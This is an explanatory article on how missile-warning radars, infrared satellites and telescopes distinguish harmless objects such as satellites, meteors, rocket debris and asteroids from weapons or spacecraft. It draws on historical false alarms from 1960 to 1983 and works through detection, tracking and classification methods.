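# How automated long-range sensors tell harmless objects from weapons, and what happens when they are wrong

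## What does it mean for a sensor system to mistake a harmless object for a weapon?

On 5 October 1960, a new US missile-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising Moon and set off the highest level of alarm at North American air defence (NORAD) headquarters in Colorado. The alarm came without predictions of where missiles would land, so the officers on duty treated it as false, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history.

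Armed forces use long-range sensors to watch for missiles and aircraft, and astronomers use them to find comets, asteroids and spacecraft. Software, backed by people, has to work out what produced each signal. The source is nearly always harmless, such as a satellite, a meteor, an airliner, a research rocket or sunlight on a cloud. The system misidentifies the source when it reports one of these as a weapon. Astronomers reason from signals in much the same way, but they usually want to know whether an object is natural or artificial, and their mistakes are less serious because no one is preparing to fire on it.

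### What the sensors measure

A ground radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes to find an object's direction and distance and, over several pulses, its motion. It works in darkness and through cloud, and it detects anything large enough that reflects radio waves. The American radars that watch for ballistic missiles also track satellites, according to the U.S. Space Force, so much of what they routinely track is harmless.

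An infrared satellite detects a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch and loses track of the missile when the motor stops burning. The U.S. Space Force says one such satellite carries two infrared sensors, one that scans the Earth continuously and one that points at chosen areas.

An optical telescope collects sunlight reflected by an object. One image gives only the object's direction and brightness, so astronomers have to work out its distance from how it moves over hours or nights. A flash detector, usually on a satellite, records how a sudden burst of light brightens and fades. The United States uses these detectors to look for nuclear explosions. An infrasound station picks up pressure waves too low for people to hear, from explosions, large meteors and rockets. These waves take most of an hour to travel 1,000 kilometres, so infrasound can help explain a distant event afterwards but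 is of little use as a warning.

### From signal to response

Information from any sensor passes through seven stages, each of which can fail in its own way: signal, detection, track, classification, threat assessment, decision and action.

The signal is energy that reaches the sensor mixed with energy from other sources. A 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which Hayes (2026) examines in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, lists the aurora, solar glare and interference among the backgrounds against which a launch has to stand out. Newer rules may have since replaced the instruction. Ray traces a series of false reports at Thule to interference from the site itself, caused by vehicles driving near the antennas and by signal generators that crews used to service the receivers.

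A detection is a signal that the system treats as a possible object because it is strong enough to cross a set threshold. The threshold must be low enough to catch a faint missile, but lowering it also lets through more noise. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) called finding the right balance "a continuing problem" after investigating a series of false alerts. Strategic Command concedes in its instruction that although operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports, the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

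Software then joins successive detections into a track, the estimated path of one object. It may mistakenly join detections of two different objects, or draw a path from too few points. Even a good early track leaves a wide margin of error. Planners of the Thule radar and its sister sites expected to predict a missile's point of impact only to within a 300-mile radius.

Classification assigns the tracked object to a type. According to Hart and Goldwater, American infrared satellites compare the heat they observe with the recorded heat signatures of Soviet missiles, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Radar can also mistake other objects for missiles. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a spent rocket body in a low orbit, close to falling back to Earth. According to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts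 and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*, the radar registered it as a submarine-launched missile, and the system generated a false launch and impact report.

A missile may threaten nobody, so systems assess the threat in a separate stage, by estimating where the missile came from and where it is going. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The system correctly classified the objects as missiles, but the problem was the estimate of their destination. According to a White House memorandum in the National Security Archive, the "fan" for one missile, the spread of places where it might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon called a conference of senior officers, which ended five minutes later, once they knew that the missiles' impact was in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. The memorandum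 reports two missile tracks, while Hart and Goldwater report four missiles.

People then decide whether the evidence amounts to an attack. Around 1980, the American command posts did this through three levels of formal conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to evaluate sensor data. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the President. As a rule, nobody took significant action until a second kind of sensor had verified the first one's report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). Officers can still believe a false report or dismiss a true one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have coped with a real attack that arrived just after a burst of erroneous data.

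Forces can still act on a false alert after a commander has confirmed that there is no threat. During a false alert on 3 June 1980, bomber crews started their engines, a step meant to help the aircraft survive an attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post, an aircraft from which commanders can direct their forces, took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

### How much time there is

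The sooner an object would arrive, the less carefully anyone can check the report of it. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes. According to a timeline from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons, infrared satellites should detect the missile shortly after launch, but ground radars detect it only 10 to 15 minutes into the flight. That leaves perhaps 15 to 20 minutes to confirm the attack, confer and respond. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive sooner than an intercontinental one. Planners in the 1950s had counted on little more time for intercontinental missiles. Ray reports that they estimated a flight time of 33 to 46 minutes and wanted at least 15 minutes of warning.

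For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces in a region, American commanders openly choose speed over certainty. Under their policy of "assured" warning, which Hayes quotes from the 2011 instruction, the system sends the fastest possible report, and the commanders accept that more of the reports will be false. For attacks on the United States itself, Strategic Command asks for warning that is both timely and unambiguous, but Hayes doubts that real information often meets that standard.

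A ship has even less time. A missile flying five metres above the waves stays below the horizon of a radar mounted 20 metres up until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about 90 seconds. At three times that speed, it takes about 30 seconds. The crew therefore has to act on much weaker evidence than an astronomer would need to publish a finding. Astronomers can often follow an object in deep space for months and change their minds several times as better measurements come in.

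### The four possible outcomes

When a system has given its answer, there are four ways in which the answer can stand to the facts.

| | The system reports a threat | The system reports no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **A threat exists** | Hit | Miss (false negative) |
| **No threat exists** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct rejection |

If engineers lower the threshold for classifying an object as a weapon, some misses become hits and some correct rejections become false alarms. They cannot reduce misses this way without risking more false alarms, unless they also improve the sensor or the classifier.

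The two mistakes also have different consequences. Under the 2011 instruction, Strategic Command counts an operator's failure to report a regional missile launch as a "mission failure". After a false report, operators send a cancellation message and announce the correction by voice. Operators therefore have reason to report a launch when they are unsure. Because real attacks are so rare, most alarms would be false even without this incentive.

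Whether an alarm counts as a hit or a false alarm depends on the question being asked. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 was a hit if the question is whether the object was a missile, but a false alarm if the question is whether the missile was heading for North America. A count of false alarms therefore means little unless its compiler says which question was used.

### Anomalies and threats

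Anomaly-detection software reports whatever departs from a description of what is normal, while threat-detection software reports whatever matches a description of weapons. Their outputs can look alike on a screen, but they support different conclusions. An anomaly could be any of an open-ended range of things, most of them harmless. Some weapons are also not unusual, since warning satellites regularly detect missiles on routine test flights.

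A sensor system can correctly identify an object as unusual without having enough evidence to call it a weapon. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was the largest rocket of its kind to fly from there, so Russian radar crews had good reason to consider it unusual. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that they also saw a resemblance to a weapon, because an American Trident missile might take a similar path to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. But being larger than earlier rockets from Andøya was not evidence of what this one carried. To conclude that it was a weapon, the crews needed evidence specific to an attack, such as other launches at the same time or a path towards Russia, and the rocket flew away from Russia.

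American figures from the same era as the Mount Hebo alert show roughly how many signals need a second look and how few still look threatening afterward. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and the end of June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences. Some dealt with changes to the sensors, and the rest followed from something physical the sensors had detected. The command posts held another 147 conferences to evaluate detections that might threaten North America, which brings the average to about seven conferences a day. Four events went as far as a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. Hayes points out that no comparable count is public for the present day, though he cites a figure of six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at one American warning base.

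### Where the error lies

After a false alarm, investigators need to know which part of the system failed, because the repair depends on it.

A sensor error is a wrong measurement, while a classifier error is a wrong label on a correct measurement. The vehicles at Thule caused sensor errors, since the receivers registered returns that matched no object in the sky. The Mount Hebo radar was tracking a real object, so its error was in classification. The same was true in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite received sunlight from high clouds and the warning system reported it as several missile launches.

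Human error occurs when a person misreads the data or mishandles the equipment. In October 1962, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and told a national command post that an attack appeared to be under way. Saalman, Saveleva Dovgal and Su (2023) add in *Mapping Cyber-related Missile and Satellite Incidents and Confidence-building Measures* that the overlapping radars that should have shown whether the attack was real were not operating.

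Some false alarms involve no object. On 9 November 1979 a training tape in a NORAD computer produced a realistic picture of a massive Soviet strike. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip in the communications equipment caused an alert by randomly putting the digit 2 into messages that should have shown zero missiles.

Saalman and colleagues divide such incidents differently, into human error, system malfunction and intentional targeting. These categories suit their subject, cyber incidents, but they group the 1983 false alarm from sunlit clouds with the 1980 false alarm from a faulty chip, even though only the first began with a sensor detecting something real. That difference matters for the four events that reached a threat assessment conference in 1979 and 1980.

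| Date | What happened | Was there an object? | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | The system reported a falling rocket body as a missile | Yes, a harmless one | Classification |
| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the NORAD computer | No | Handling of a training tape |
| 15 March 1980 | The possible impact area of a Soviet training launch reached North America | Yes, a real missile bound for Kamchatka | Estimate of the destination |
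| 3 June 1980 | Command posts received false missile counts | No | Communications hardware |

Only the Mount Hebo alert is strictly a case of a harmless object mistaken for a weapon, though the tape and chip incidents are useful comparisons. In both of those, as Forden describes, officers checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, found no missiles and stood the forces down. That check works when the sensors have detected nothing, but much less well when an object has been misidentified, because the raw data then contain a real signal and rechecking them confirms that something is there. To find the mistake, officers need a different kind of sensor or better knowledge of how harmless objects appear on the sensor they already have.

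## How do radars and infrared satellites recognise a missile?

A warning radar measures an object's distance, direction and speed, while an infrared satellite measures where a hot point is and how brightly it glows. These sensors rarely give operators a picture that shows the shape of a missile, so software has to infer what the object is from the measurements, mostly from how it moves and how much heat it gives off.

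### What a radar echo contains

A radar measures an object's range by timing the delay between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. The waves travel at about 300,000 kilometres per second and cover the distance twice, so the range is half the delay multiplied by that speed. An echo that returns after 20 milliseconds comes from an object 3,000 kilometres away.

The length of the pulse limits how much detail the radar can pick out. A one-microsecond pulse separates objects about 150 metres apart, according to *Introduction to Radar Systems*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory lecture (ODonnell, 2002). If a warhead and a piece of its booster are closer together than that along the line of sight, their echoes merge. A shorter pulse would separate them, but it would carry less energy and so have a shorter range. To get fine detail at long range, engineers vary the frequency or phase within a long pulse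 and compress the echo in the receiver.

A radar determines an object's direction from where its antenna is pointing. Ray describes how each search antenna at Thule swept its beams from side to side in two flat fans, 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile climbing over the Arctic would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, giving the computers two positions and the time between them. A separate tracking radar, which could swivel to follow a single object, was added in 1961, partly to reduce false alarms.

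An approaching object also raises the frequency of the echo, a change called the Doppler shift. The shift is 2vf/c, where v is the object's speed towards the radar, f the transmitted frequency and c the speed of light. The Thule radars worked at around 425 megahertz, where an object closing at 7 kilometres per second shifts the echo by about 20,000 hertz and an airliner closing at 250 metres per second shifts it by about 700. However, the shift depends only on motion along the line of sight. A missile flying straight across the beam produces almost none, so the software has to calculate its speed from successive positions.

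The strength of the echo depends on the object's radar cross-section, the area of an idealised reflector that would send back the same amount of energy. This can differ greatly from the object's physical size. A smooth cone seen nose-on returns very little energy, while a flat metal panel facing the radar returns a great deal. The echo from a tumbling object therefore rises and falls as its orientation changes. Distance matters even more because the echo weakens with the fourth power of the range, so an object twice as far away returns one-sixteenth of the energy.

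A ground radar also cannot detect an object until it rises above the radar's horizon. An object 1,000 kilometres up comes into view only within about 3,400 kilometres, measured along the ground. *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (Podvig, 1994) puts the resulting warning of an intercontinental attack at about ten minutes for radars on a country's own territory, and up to 20 minutes for the American radars built closer to the Soviet Union.

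A radar's frequency affects what it is good for. The current American missile-defence radars listed by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, range from ultrahigh-frequency early-warning sets to X-band sets with wavelengths of about three centimetres. The longer ultrahigh-frequency waves suit searches of a large volume of sky, while the shorter X-band waves allow finer measurements, which help to tell a warhead from the debris around it.

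### How strong is strong enough?

Every receiver produces some noise of its own. The radar divides what it receives into cells, each of which covers a small block of distance and direction, and compares the power in each cell with a threshold. In a cell that contains nothing but noise, the power fluctuates at random, and the chance that it exceeds the threshold is

P = exp(−T/N)

where T is the threshold and N is the mean noise power. The formula, which Purdue University's *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection* gives in rearranged form, holds for the simplest kind of receiver noise. If T is 13.8 times N, P is one in a million. That sounds safe, but a radar that tests a million cells a second will still make one false detection every second, or 86,400 a day, with nothing in the sky.

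P falls exponentially as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold by half, to 20.7 times N, cuts P to one in a billion, and the same radar then makes a false detection about once every 17 minutes.

Raising the threshold makes the radar miss more objects. For an object whose echo fluctuates, Purdue University's lecture gives the chance of detection as P raised to the power 1/(1+S), where S is the ratio of the average echo to the average noise. An echo 100 times as strong as the noise crosses the lower threshold 87 per cent of the time and the higher one 81 per cent. For an echo only ten times as strong as the noise, the chance falls from 28 per cent to 15 per cent. A higher threshold therefore reduces detection most for small or distant objects, and warheads are often both small and distant.

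The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Detection Theory* describes a common radar setting that gives a 90 per cent chance of detection and a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. A steady echo has to be about 20 times as strong as the noise to meet both figures, and a fluctuating echo about 125 times as strong. If a single pulse is too weak, the radar can combine 100 pulses in step with one another to detect the same object about three times as far away, but it has to spend 100 times as long looking in each direction.

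This assumes that the engineers know N. If the real noise is twice what they assumed, a threshold meant to be 13.8 times the noise is only 6.9 times as high. The chance of a false detection in each cell rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the radar in the example makes a thousand false detections a second. Most radars therefore estimate the noise continuously from the cells around the one under test and adjust the threshold to match.

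Setting the detection threshold from the average of the surrounding cells works well where the background is even. ODonnell shows that at the edge of a rain cloud, part of that average comes from clear air, so the threshold is too low for the first cells inside the rain and false detections multiply. When two real objects are close together, each raises the threshold for the other and may hide it. Averaging the cells on each side separately and using the higher figure reduces the false alarms at the edge of the cloud, but a neighbouring object can still hide a target.

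### Joining detections into a track

Random noise rarely looks like a real object for long. Suppose a radar makes one false detection a second, and its software starts a track only if the next scan shows a second detection in one of the 1,000 cells that a real object could have reached. Noise will cause a detection somewhere in those cells about once in a thousand tries, so a false pair occurs about every 17 minutes. Two detections give a rough velocity, which might narrow the search for a third to 100 cells. A false set of three would then occur about once every four months.

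Requiring detections on three scans in a row also rejects some real objects. If the radar detects an object on 87 per cent of scans, it will detect it three times in a row only 66 per cent of the time. O'Donnell describes a more forgiving rule, which requires at least M detections in N scans. With three out of five, the same object passes 98 per cent of the time, but the radar also produces somewhat more false tracks.

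The arithmetic holds only if the noise in one scan is independent of the noise in the next. Interference from a fixed source can break that condition, and a harmless object always does, because it is there each time the radar scans. At Thule, officers could discount interference that appeared in only one fan. But satellites and their fragments crossed both fans, and Ray reports that they set off alarms there and at the sister site in Alaska.

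Software commonly uses a Kalman filter to follow an object. The filter uses its latest estimate of the object's position and velocity to predict where the object will be at the next measurement, and calculates how uncertain that prediction is. When the measurement arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the measurement. The more uncertain the prediction is compared with the measurement, the further the estimate moves.

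For example, the filter might predict a range of 1,000 kilometres with a typical error of 4 kilometres, while the radar measures 1,005 kilometres with a typical error of 2. The filter gives the measurement a weight of 4²/(4² + 2²), or 0.8. The new estimate is 1,000 + 0.8 × 5, or 1,004 kilometres, and its typical error is about 1.8 kilometres, smaller than the prediction's or the measurement's. The filter corrects the velocity at the same time. If the radar had measured 1,100 kilometres, the software would normally have assigned the detection to another object, because the gap would be more than 20 times the expected error.

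The prediction step requires a description of the forces on the object, and these are hardest to describe during re-entry. *Two novel costs for determining the tuning parameters of the Kalman Filter* (2011) simulates an object that comes in at a height of 88 kilometres and a speed of 2.29 kilometres per second, tracked by a radar that measures only its range and its angle above the horizon. The filter is given the object's ballistic coefficient, a measure of how little the air slows it, but the estimation still becomes delicate at a height of about nine kilometres, where the formula for air density changes abruptly. *Application of Extended Kalman Filter to Tactical Ballistic Missile Re-entry Problem* (2007) runs a similar simulation with several values of the coefficient and reports that the filter performs well.

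A real tracker has to estimate an object's ballistic coefficient while following it, and the estimate helps identify the object. A dense, pointed warhead keeps most of its speed until it is deep in the atmosphere, while an empty fuel tank starts to slow much higher up.

### Where it came from and where it will land

Once a missile's engine has stopped and it is above the atmosphere, gravity is practically the only force on it. Its position and velocity at one moment then determine the rest of its path, an ellipse with the centre of the Earth at one focus. Unlike a satellite's ellipse, which stays clear of the ground, a missile's crosses the Earth's surface at two points. The software follows the ellipse forwards to estimate where the missile will land and backwards to estimate where it was launched.

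Both estimates need corrections. The Earth turns under the missile, by about 800 kilometres at the equator during a 30-minute flight. The ellipse also does not describe the first few minutes of flight, when the engine is running, or the last minute, when the air slows the warhead.

Small errors in velocity cause large errors in the impact point. On an efficient 10,000-kilometre flight, an error of one metre per second in the speed at burnout, when the engine stops, moves the impact point by about six kilometres. The 300-mile radius that Thule's planners accepted corresponds to a speed error of about 80 metres per second, or just over one per cent.

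Gene McManus, a technician who worked at Thule, writes in *BMEWS* (1996) that two mainframe computers at the site compared the angles, speeds and Doppler shifts of tracked objects with models of a real threat. If the data matched, a map at NORAD showed the probable impact area as an ellipse.

### The heat of a launch

An infrared satellite can detect the missile earlier, while its engine is still burning. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) cites an estimate of about five minutes of powered flight for a long-range missile, but assumes three minutes in its own analysis. On a 10,000-kilometre flight, a missile that burns for three minutes is about 200 kilometres up when its engine stops.

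A missile's exhaust plume is much hotter than anything else of its size in view. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) assumes that an intercontinental missile's plume radiates a million times as strongly as a civilian jet. This figure is a design assumption, not a measurement, but it explains why airliners cause wide-area warning satellites little trouble. Podvig calculates that detecting a plume does not require an especially sensitive detector. The difficulty is separating the plume from the background, mainly sunlight reflected by the Earth.

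Designers filter out most of that sunlight by choosing wavelengths that the exhaust emits strongly and the air absorbs. According to *MSTI-3 Background Data-Collection Experiments*, by Jeffrey, Albright and colleagues, water vapour in the exhaust radiates strongly at about 2.7 micrometres, carbon dioxide at about 4.3 and carbon monoxide at about 4.7. The air also contains water vapour and carbon dioxide, which absorb the same wavelengths. Sunlight reflected from low clouds or the ground passes through this air twice, on the way down and on the way back up, so very little of it reaches the satellite. Once a missile has climbed above most of the water vapour, its light reaches the satellite almost unhindered.

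The atmospheric absorption that blocks light from clouds also hides the missile while it is low. At a wavelength in the centre of an absorption band, the satellite receives almost nothing from the clouds but detects the missile late. Moving towards the edge of the band allows earlier detection but lets in more light from clouds. Jeffrey and colleagues identify sunlight reflected by clouds above about six kilometres as the most important source of clutter in the 2.7-micrometre band, and they say such clouds are common.

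Before the measuring satellite MSTI-3 flew, one group of researchers considered the existing records of the infrared background too sparse to predict how often a new sensor would give a false alarm. In about 15 minutes of data from a 1991 space shuttle flight, brightness had varied by 5.6 per cent around its average even in a narrow band near 4.3 micrometres, where they had expected the scene to look almost uniform.

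Satellites can also recognise a missile by how the brightness of its exhaust plume changes over time. In *SBIRS* (2008), an Arms Control Wonk blog post about American warning satellites, Forden explains that the plume dims and then brightens again as the missile climbs. Low in the atmosphere, unburnt fuel keeps burning in the surrounding air, and the plume is brightest at a height of around 20 kilometres. Between roughly 40 and 90 kilometres, it is dimmer because there is too little oxygen for this burning, and because the exhaust leaves the fast-moving rocket almost at rest relative to the air, so friction reheats it less. Higher still, shock waves heat the plume and it brightens again. There is no reason to expect a glint off a cloud, a refinery flare or a forest fire to follow this sequence.

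Movement also helps satellites recognise a missile. Software can subtract one image from the next, which removes anything that hasn't moved or changed brightness, and then check whether the remaining hot points form a path. A missile passes over successive patches of ground, each perhaps a kilometre or two wide, at a steadily rising speed. The subtraction is never perfect. If the satellite's line of sight wobbles slightly, the edge of a bright cloud shifts between neighbouring detectors and can look like a new source of heat.

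The plume vanishes at burnout. Jeffrey and colleagues assume that a spent booster coasting through space is about 100 times fainter than even a weak upper-stage plume. The missile's speed and direction at burnout largely determine where the warhead will go, so the last seconds of powered flight are the most useful for predicting impact. One satellite can measure only the direction from itself to the missile, and locating the missile requires either a second satellite or an assumption about how the missile climbs. American operators use the infrared data to calculate flight paths and possible impact points, according to Spaceflight101's *SBIRS Satellite Overview*, and to tell radars where to look, according to Aviation Week's *An Exclusive Look At Sbirs And Its Capabilities* (2015).

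### Looking down or looking past the edge

A satellite can look for plumes against the Earth or against the cold sky just beyond the Earth's edge. The United States chose to look for them against the Earth. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, can see about 42 per cent of the planet's surface, including the oceans, so it can detect submarine launches and short-range missiles that never rise very high. But its software also has to deal with every sunlit cloud in view. When the Sun, a reflecting surface and the satellite line up, the glint can overwhelm the signal from any target on Earth.

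The first Soviet warning satellites looked past the edge. Podvig shows the geometry with a right-angled triangle. For the line from the satellite to the missile to clear the cloud tops and continue into space, the satellite must be low in the sky as seen from the missile, at an angle no greater than α, where

cos α = (R + H_cloud) / (R + H_burnout)

With an Earth radius R of 6,378 kilometres, cloud tops at 10 kilometres and burnout at 200 kilometres, α is about 14 degrees. Everything behind the missile is then black, and the detectors need to cover only a strip about a tenth of a degree high.

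This made detection easier but limited what the system could do. One satellite could watch a band of territory about 3,000 kilometres wide at any moment. Keeping the American missile fields in view all day took nine satellites on long elliptical orbits, each useful for about 160 minutes at a time. Around sunset at those fields, direct sunlight could blind one or two of the satellites. The system could not warn of missiles launched at sea, and it gave little information about the direction of flight. It also could not detect missiles that burned out at low altitude, before rising above the Earth's edge.

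Western analysts usually attributed the Soviet choice of orbit to weak detectors. Podvig thinks inexperience mattered at least as much, since the Soviet Union had no geostationary satellite of any kind until 1974.

Even against a dark background, a satellite can pick up light that does not come from a missile. Auroras and the faint glow of the upper atmosphere appear above the Earth's edge, and in September 1983 sunlight reflected from high clouds reached a Soviet satellite even though its viewing angle was designed to keep such light out.

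The United States still uses satellites to detect missiles, but it is replacing the older ones. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a constellation that began in the 1970s. RTX (2026) announced in April that its subsidiary Raytheon had delivered the second sensor for a new series of geosynchronous satellites. Geosynchronous satellites have a poor view of the far north, and ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force FY27 Budget Request for Key Orbital Capabilities* describes a plan for two more satellites on elliptical orbits to watch it. The Space Force has since requested no money for those two and says that satellites in lower orbits will cover the region.

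### Telling a missile from everything else

No single measurement identifies a missile, so classification software checks whether several measurements together match a known type of object. Engineers traditionally set the expected range of each measurement for each type, though newer classifiers may learn these ranges from examples. The table gives typical round figures, and individual objects can fall outside them.

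| Object | Speed | Acceleration | Path | Heat | Radar return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile in powered flight | From zero to about 7 km/s within minutes | Strong and sustained, several times gravity | Steep climb that gradually tips over | Very bright plume until burnout | Strong, from a body many metres long |
| Coasting warhead | Up to about 7 km/s, slower at the top of its arc | Gravity only | Ellipse that meets the ground | Faint until re-entry | Weak, often well under 1 m² |
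| Re-entering satellite or rocket stage | Nearly 8 km/s until the air slows it | Slight drag for days or weeks, then rapid slowing | Almost level, with a long shallow descent | Faint in orbit, bright during re-entry | Several m² for a large stage, far less for fragments |
| Meteor | 11 to 72 km/s on entry | Violent slowing | Nearly straight streak | Flash that usually lasts seconds | Brief, mostly from the electrically charged trail |
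| Aircraft | About 0.25 km/s for an airliner, two or three times that for a fast jet | Small, except in turns | Mostly level, usually below 15 km | Warm engines | About 1 to 100 m², much less for stealth types |
| Bird | 10 to 25 m/s | Small and irregular | Low, often wandering | Body warmth | About 0.01 m² or less, more for a flock |
| Balloon | That of the wind | Very small | Drifts, sometimes above 30 km | Close to that of the surrounding air | Weak from the skin, stronger from a metal payload |

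The most useful difference in speed in the table is between meteors and missiles. Anything that falls to Earth from beyond its gravity arrives at 11 kilometres per second or more, because the fall alone produces that speed. The upper limit of 72 is the speed at which the Earth, circling the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, would meet an oncoming object travelling at about 42, the fastest an object can move at this distance and stay bound to the Sun. A long-range missile reaches about 7, and if it went much faster, it would go into orbit or miss its target. A good measurement of speed above the atmosphere is therefore enough to tell a meteor from a missile.

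The difference in speed is less useful when the measurement is poor or late. A meteor that crosses a radar beam at 30 kilometres per second may show only a few kilometres per second of Doppler shift, and one that has passed through most of the atmosphere may have slowed to the speed of a missile. Infrared and optical sensors that record only a flash do not measure speed at all.

Falling space debris is harder to tell from a missile. In its last orbits, a satellite or rocket stage moves at nearly 8 kilometres per second, only a little faster than a long-range missile, and an early track may not be accurate enough to tell the two speeds apart. The path is a better guide, since debris comes in almost level after circling the Earth many times, while a missile climbs far above the atmosphere and drops steeply. But a radar that first detects the debris low on the horizon has only a short section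 of the path to fit an ellipse to. If the fitted ellipse meets the ground, the software will calculate an impact point, and if it follows the ellipse backwards, it will also calculate a launch point, although nothing was launched there. The Mount Hebo radar produced a false launch and impact report of this kind in 1979. The most reliable protection is to check each new track against a current catalogue of orbiting objects before raising an alarm.

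An adversary can make every row of the table less reliable by giving a decoy the features of a weapon or a weapon the features of something harmless.

A space rocket is even harder to tell from a missile, because its plume and climb can match a missile's for the first few minutes of powered flight. The U.S. Air Force's *Second SBIRS payload completes early on-orbit checkout* (2008) describes an infrared picture from one of its satellites as a missile launch seen through clouds. The picture appears to show the 11 June 2008 launch that Forden models in his post on Arms Control Wonk, and the rocket in his model is a Delta II, which carries satellites. A space rocket's path differs from a missile's only once the rocket levels out and accelerates to orbital speed, so operators depend on knowing about scheduled launches in advance.

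## How can a comet or asteroid be told from a spacecraft?

Through most telescopes, an asteroid and an empty rocket stage both look like a point of light moving against the stars. The Minor Planet Center, the international clearing house for such observations, sometimes catalogues a spacecraft as an asteroid. It did so on 2 January 2025 with an object it named 2018 CN41. Less than 17 hours later, it announced it was deleting the entry because the object was the Tesla car that SpaceX had launched into orbit around the Sun in 2018 (Loeb and Cloete, *Is the "Dark Comet" 2005 VL1 the Venera 2 Spacecraft?*, 2025).

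Astronomers have several tests to tell natural objects from artificial ones. They can apply the first test within days of a discovery, but later ones may need a larger telescope, a close pass or weeks of tracking.

### Orbit

A few nights of observations give an object's rough orbit and its speed relative to the Earth, leaving out the speed that the Earth's gravity adds. Kareta, Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *On The Lunar Origin of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PT5*, looked through about 17,000 recorded close approaches since 2000. Nearly all the objects passed at between 3 and 22 kilometres per second, and only about a dozen were slower than 0.7 kilometres per second. A rocket stage that only just escaped the Earth tends to come back slowly, because its orbit around the Sun is still much like ours. A rock knocked off the Moon by an impact also tends to return slowly, so a slow approach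 is a reason to suspect a spacecraft but not proof of one.

The next step is to trace the orbit back in time and check whether the object was near the Earth during a rocket launch. De la Fuente Marcos and de la Fuente Marcos (2015), in *Infrequent visitors of the Kozai kind*, list 15 objects on very Earth-like orbits. Eleven had last come close before the first spacecraft flew in 1957. Of the other four, only 2006 RH120 matched a launch. It had passed closest on 15 May 1979, the day the Soviet Union launched the satellite Kosmos 1098. Yet 2006 RH120 is a natural object, and the match was a coincidence.

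Tracing an orbit backwards works only if the orbit is predictable and someone has recorded where the spacecraft went. Slow passes by the Earth magnify small errors, and Kareta and colleagues cannot reliably trace 2024 PT5 back beyond 1937. Records of distant spacecraft are also incomplete. The catalogue has listed the Rosetta comet probe as 2007 VN84, the Gaia space telescope as 2015 HP116 and the Japanese probe Hayabusa 2, three days after its launch, as 2014 XX39. All three were working spacecraft whose operators knew where they were. The telescopes had detected and located them correctly, and the errors were in classifying them.

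An object from another star system moves too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it, so it follows an open curve called a hyperbola. The curve shows where the object came from but not whether it is natural, because an interstellar probe would arrive on the same kind of path.

### Coma, colour and changes in brightness

When a comet nears the Sun, its ice turns to gas and carries dust away, forming a hazy envelope called the coma and often a tail. A coma that contains water is strong evidence that an object is a comet. The absence of a coma is much weaker evidence that it is a spacecraft, because asteroids normally have none and a comet far from the Sun may not have formed one yet. Davenport, Sheikh and colleagues (2025) mention in *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* that technology could be buried inside a comet. A coma does not rule this out, but it is not evidence for it either.

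A spectrum shows how much sunlight an object reflects at each wavelength. Silicate rock absorbs light in a broad band near one micrometre, which helps tell it from the painted or bare metal of a rocket. Kareta and colleagues found this band in the light of 2024 PT5, an object about 10 metres across. The rest of the spectrum matched samples of lunar soil about three times as closely as it matched any standard class of asteroid, and they concluded that the object is a piece of the Moon. They had to work quickly because the object was already fading nine days after its discovery.

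When an object is too faint for a good spectrum, astronomers can compare its brightness through a few coloured filters. Fedorets, Micheli and colleagues (2020), in *Establishing Earth's minimoon population through characterization of asteroid 2020 CD3*, did this for a boulder about 1.2 metres across that the Earth had temporarily captured. Its colours fitted silicate rock and lacked the extreme redness of many artificial objects. Astronomers at first took another object, J002E3, for an asteroid, but later used its spectra, colours and orbit to identify it as part of an Apollo rocket, probably the upper stage from Apollo 12.

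Changes in brightness are less useful. An irregular object brightens and dims as it turns, which shows roughly how fast it spins and how elongated it is, but both rocks and rocket stages tumble. Kareta and colleagues watched 2024 PT5 for 40 minutes and saw almost no change, while another team saw considerable variation at a different time. These changes help more when someone has proposed a specific shape, such as a thin sheet, because astronomers can calculate how its brightness would vary.

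### Radar

Radar measures a nearby asteroid's distance and speed far more precisely than a telescope can, and it can show the asteroid's size and rotation. But few objects come close enough to return a usable echo.

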